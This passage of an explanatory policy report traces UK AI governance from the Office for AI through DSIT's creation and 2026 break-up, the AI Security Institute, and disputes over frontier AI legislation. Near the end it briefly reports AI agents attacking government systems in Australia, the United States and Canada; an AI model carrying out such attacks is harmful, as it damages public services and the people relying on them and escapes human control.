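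The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was closer to the government on timing. In *Large language models and generative AI*, published four days before the February response, the committee agreed it was too early for extensive legislation on these models. But it wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to demand information and audit AI systems, backed by meaningful penalties. This would have addressed the differences between regulators' powers that DCMS had identified in 2022. The government's policy was to review those powers, and DCMS had already said it did not think they needed to be equal.

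Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wanted to replace much of the scheme. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023, would have put principles into law, created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and find gaps, and required companies using AI to appoint a responsible officer. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, opposed it in March 2024, repeating the government's argument that it was too soon to legislate. The bill passed the Lords but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025.

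Much of the work of Holmes's proposed Authority would have been coordination, so it was less of a rival to existing regulators than the government's warnings about a single regulator might suggest. DSIT had already given similar work to its own officials, and the disagreement was largely about whether those officials should be independent and have a basis in law.

### What regulators published

The plans that regulators published in spring 2024 show how unevenly the scheme fitted them.

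The ICO was in the strongest position. In *Regulating AI: The ICO's strategic approach* (2024), it explained that the white paper's principles closely matched ones already in data protection law. It had issued guidance on AI for several years, updated that guidance to cover fairness, and could punish organisations that broke the law.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, took a similar position in its *AI Update* (2024). It matched the principles to rules it already had, such as the duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. It saw no immediate need for a separate set of AI rules.

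The EHRC had a much wider remit and fewer tools. It made AI a strategic priority in 2022, but in its 2024 update it stressed its limited resources and chose a few areas to focus on, including recruitment and police use of facial recognition.

A statutory duty would probably have changed little at the ICO or the Financial Conduct Authority, which were already applying equivalent rules. It would have given the EHRC a clearer mandate on AI, but no money and no power to fine. The critics who asked for both the duty and resources had the better argument, since neither would have helped a weak regulator much without the other.

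### Ten officials and a risk register

The central functions were supposed to help ministers spot problems like these and decide when to step in. Donelan told MPs in December 2023 that DSIT had begun work on them, and described the result as "a support function" for regulators. By February 2024 the department had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor risks across sectors and assess how well the government and regulators were dealing with them.

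The minister Saqib Bhatti said on 19 February that 10 officials worked in the central AI risk function, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They were responsible for the AI risk register, and teams in at least 15 other departments handled AI risks in their own areas. Ten people could reasonably compile a register from what those departments and the regulators told them, but they probably could not also have kept a close watch on AI across the whole economy.

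DSIT wanted the register to be a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups, and planned a targeted consultation on it during 2024. It also planned to consult that spring on how to measure whether the scheme was working. The white paper scheduled a draft register and a first evaluation report for after March 2024.

Neither the register nor the evaluation seems to have been made public. The register may have been useful within government, but outsiders could not check which risks officials had included or which they thought no regulator covered. The lack of a published evaluation mattered more for the dispute over the duty, because ministers had said that monitoring would show whether regulators needed a legal obligation to apply the principles. Without it, Parliament could not tell whether the voluntary scheme was enough.

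## The move into DSIT, the end of the Office and the break-up of DSIT

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. He broke up BEIS and moved its science and technology responsibilities to DSIT, along with digital policy from DCMS. The Office for AI, until then a joint unit, moved into DSIT and answered to a single secretary of state, Michelle Donelan.

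The move into DSIT made little difference to the work at first. The Office kept its name and finished the white paper, which DSIT published the following month. Its officials no longer had to satisfy two sets of ministers, but other departments still controlled most of what the National AI Strategy had promised.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, approved of the new department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop wrote for the institute that DSIT brought related policies together and that business and scientists had warmly welcomed it. She acknowledged that it at first "struggled to exercise clout across government". The department was fairly small, with a little over 2,000 staff.

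### The taskforce, the summit and the Institute

In the white paper, ministers had called specific action on large language models premature. A month later they announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and the Office's team helped to set it up. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June 2023. Ministers first wanted the taskforce to build British expertise in these models and make them safe. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it was concentrating on the models' dangers.

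The Office had drafted policy and pressed other departments to make progress, whereas the taskforce hired technical specialists from industry who could examine the models themselves. Its advisory panel included Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern AI.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI. No law required AI companies to publish their safety policies or to test models before release, but Donelan told MPs in December that the leading companies had published their policies at her request and that the summit had secured an agreement on such testing.

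The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), its three jobs were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety and lead an international coalition of similar bodies. The Institute was now doing much of the long-term AI safety work that ministers had asked the Office to coordinate in 2021.

Staff numbers grew quickly, to far more than a small joint unit could have held. Sarah Munby of DSIT told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that around 120 people, about 6% of the department, worked in dedicated AI teams (*Oral evidence*, 2023). That figure left out teams, such as online safety, that spent part of their time on AI. Two months later the minister Saqib Bhatti said the AI Policy Directorate and the Institute had roughly 200 officials between them, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The two counts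 may not cover the same teams, so DSIT did not necessarily gain 80 people over the winter.

### The end of the name

Donelan dropped the Office's name in a written statement on 6 February 2024, the day DSIT published its response to the white paper consultation. She wrote that AI had "become central to the wider work of DSIT and Government" and that the department would therefore "no longer maintain the branding of a separate 'Office for AI'".

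This was more a change of name than a closure. A notice on the Office's government web page, *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, states that it is now part of the AI Policy Directorate. According to Bhatti's answer, teams across the Directorate and the Institute covered regulation, strategy and risk, British capability and international work, which included most of what the Office used to do.

Donelan's reason was plausible, since a separate brand makes less sense when a whole department works on the subject. But ministers had made the Office responsible for delivering the National AI Strategy, and the written statement did not mention the Strategy or say who would deliver the rest of it.

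### Labour's plan and its promised law

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that month, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those developers, and its list of bills included none on AI. Labour differed from the Conservatives mainly on timing, because Donelan had already raised the idea of binding rules for the same companies in February.

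Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state, started with how government was organised. In July 2024 the Government Digital Service moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, which became the "digital centre" of government. For the first time, one department was responsible for both AI policy and most of the work on using AI in public services. The National Audit Office had been concerned that these responsibilities were split between departments.

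The move caused problems. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* cites a finding by the Commons science committee that the reorganisation caused operational delays. Dunlop also mentions trouble filling senior posts.

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Its 50 recommendations covered much the same subjects as the 2021 Strategy, mostly computing power, data, skills and adoption. In practice it replaced the Strategy as the government's plan for AI. One recommendation led to the Sovereign AI Unit, which is meant to help build strong AI companies in Britain.

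A month later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the Institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other teams in DSIT dealt with.

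Kyle said these were the priorities the Institute had "always focussed on", and he kept within its remit the possibility that models themselves might become dangerous. The new name narrowed the Institute's public image more than its research. It also made clear that the Institute would not deal with problems such as biased recruitment tools.

More than two years after the King's Speech, the government had not introduced the promised bill on the most powerful AI models.

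### The break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days, less than three and a half years after Sunak created it. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet published on 22 July, set out a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would house Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The government also renamed the business department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

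Further details came out over the summer. Ministers answered questions from peers, as reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, and sent MPs a letter in September that Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, described. The main pieces went to these places:

| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office and the new prime minister's office |
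| Use of AI in the Civil Service | Cabinet Office |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; the Sovereign AI Unit; UK Research and Innovation | BIST |
| Government Digital Service, cyber security, online safety, digital skills | DCMS |
| AI Economics Institute | Prime minister's office and the Treasury, jointly |

The fact sheet does not mention the AI Policy Directorate, the Office's direct successor. Judging by the table, the Directorate's strategy work went to the centre of government and its growth work to BIST.

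A new AI Taskforce, reporting to the prime minister, would drive the overall strategy. It is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce that became the Institute. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced its chair, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. In September the government linked the Taskforce to the Institute by appointing Dr Jade Leung as the Institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

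Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in DSIT, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, which means he sits in its meetings without being a full member (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). This was a real gain in standing, since the Lords had asked in 2018 which cabinet member was responsible for AI and got no answer. But Narayan serves in both the prime minister's office and BIST, which looks much like the old joint unit.

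### The arguments over the break-up

The government argued that technology should not have its own department. According to the fact sheet, technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all industry and public services, so each function should sit where it could have the most effect. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told peers that the result would be "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that putting research beside business and trade would help turn British inventions into products.

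The reasoning for breaking up DSIT was that AI now mattered to everything the government did, so it no longer needed DSIT. Donelan had used similar reasoning to drop the Office's name in 2024, arguing that AI was part of all the department's work and no longer needed a separate Office.

Dunlop called the decision a mistake. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost productivity, and DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation. She thought DSIT's great advantage was that it could consider AI "in the round", alongside other technologies and the government's own digital plans. If Burnham doubted that DSIT had enough influence, he could have backed it.

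Her best example is the use of AI in public services. The Cabinet Office now leads on adoption, but the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's own AI development team, is in DCMS, which is not one of Narayan's two departments. Dunlop also points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise public services when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre does not guarantee results.

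Others worried about lost time. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that a new organisation takes 12 months to settle, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". Before the announcement, the trade body techUK and the Startup Coalition had warned that the reorganisation would be the wrong change at the wrong time.

The early evidence supports the critics on disruption. More than seven weeks after the abolition, the government had still not settled where some policy areas and corporate functions would go, and ministers hoped to finish the transfers by the end of September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). Some staff did not know where they would work.

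The government has a better argument on influence. The Office and then DSIT struggled to get larger departments to cooperate, and a taskforce that answers to the prime minister should find this easier. It is too early to tell whether this will make up for the disruption.

### Policy at the end of 2026

That autumn, reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada put more pressure on ministers to legislate. A government spokesperson said it would be wrong to assume that the existing framework would "always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, saying he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

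Narayan was less open to the idea at Labour's party conference. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

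This was a weak argument. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. More importantly, British copyright law does little about models trained elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

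The government's fullest account of its policy came on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced or confirmed several measures:

- The AI Security Institute, now with more than 100 technical specialists, had kept its access to the most powerful models before release and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
- The government would extend a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.
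- Officials were drawing up plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.
- Ministers were considering whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, so that operators of essential services would report near misses involving AI.

Most of these measures are meant to defend Britain against AI that others have built. None of them obliges developers to do anything, and the Institute had kept its access only after weeks of talks with the companies and the US government.

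In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary." He compared the Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that early factory laws had failed because the state could not enforce them. The comparison leaves out that Parliament gave the inspectors legal powers to enter the mills, whereas the Institute can test a model before release only if its developer agrees.

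In November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the Institute as a world-class centre in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but stressed that it is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The report listed ten gaps, including that the government had no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt a release, and that companies did not have to report incidents. The committee's recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

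Burnham responded to the growing alarm with a new committee, more money and diplomacy. On 30 November he announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Lords had asked for one in December 2020. The Budget had also put £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services.

Burnham wanted other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so that humans would always keep control of AI systems and independent experts could check how developers manage the risks. At his request, the AI Security Institute published the private briefing its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written for him, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham asked the developers to be open about what they knew.

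A week later Reynolds ruled out making them do so by law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He worried mainly that Britain might lose access to the models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials feared that the Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

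The autumn's negotiations suggest that this fear has some basis. But companies that might withdraw access in response to a law might also withdraw it for other reasons, and under the voluntary system the government could not stop them. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would give ministers some leverage over foreign developers that valued British customers enough to accept the terms.
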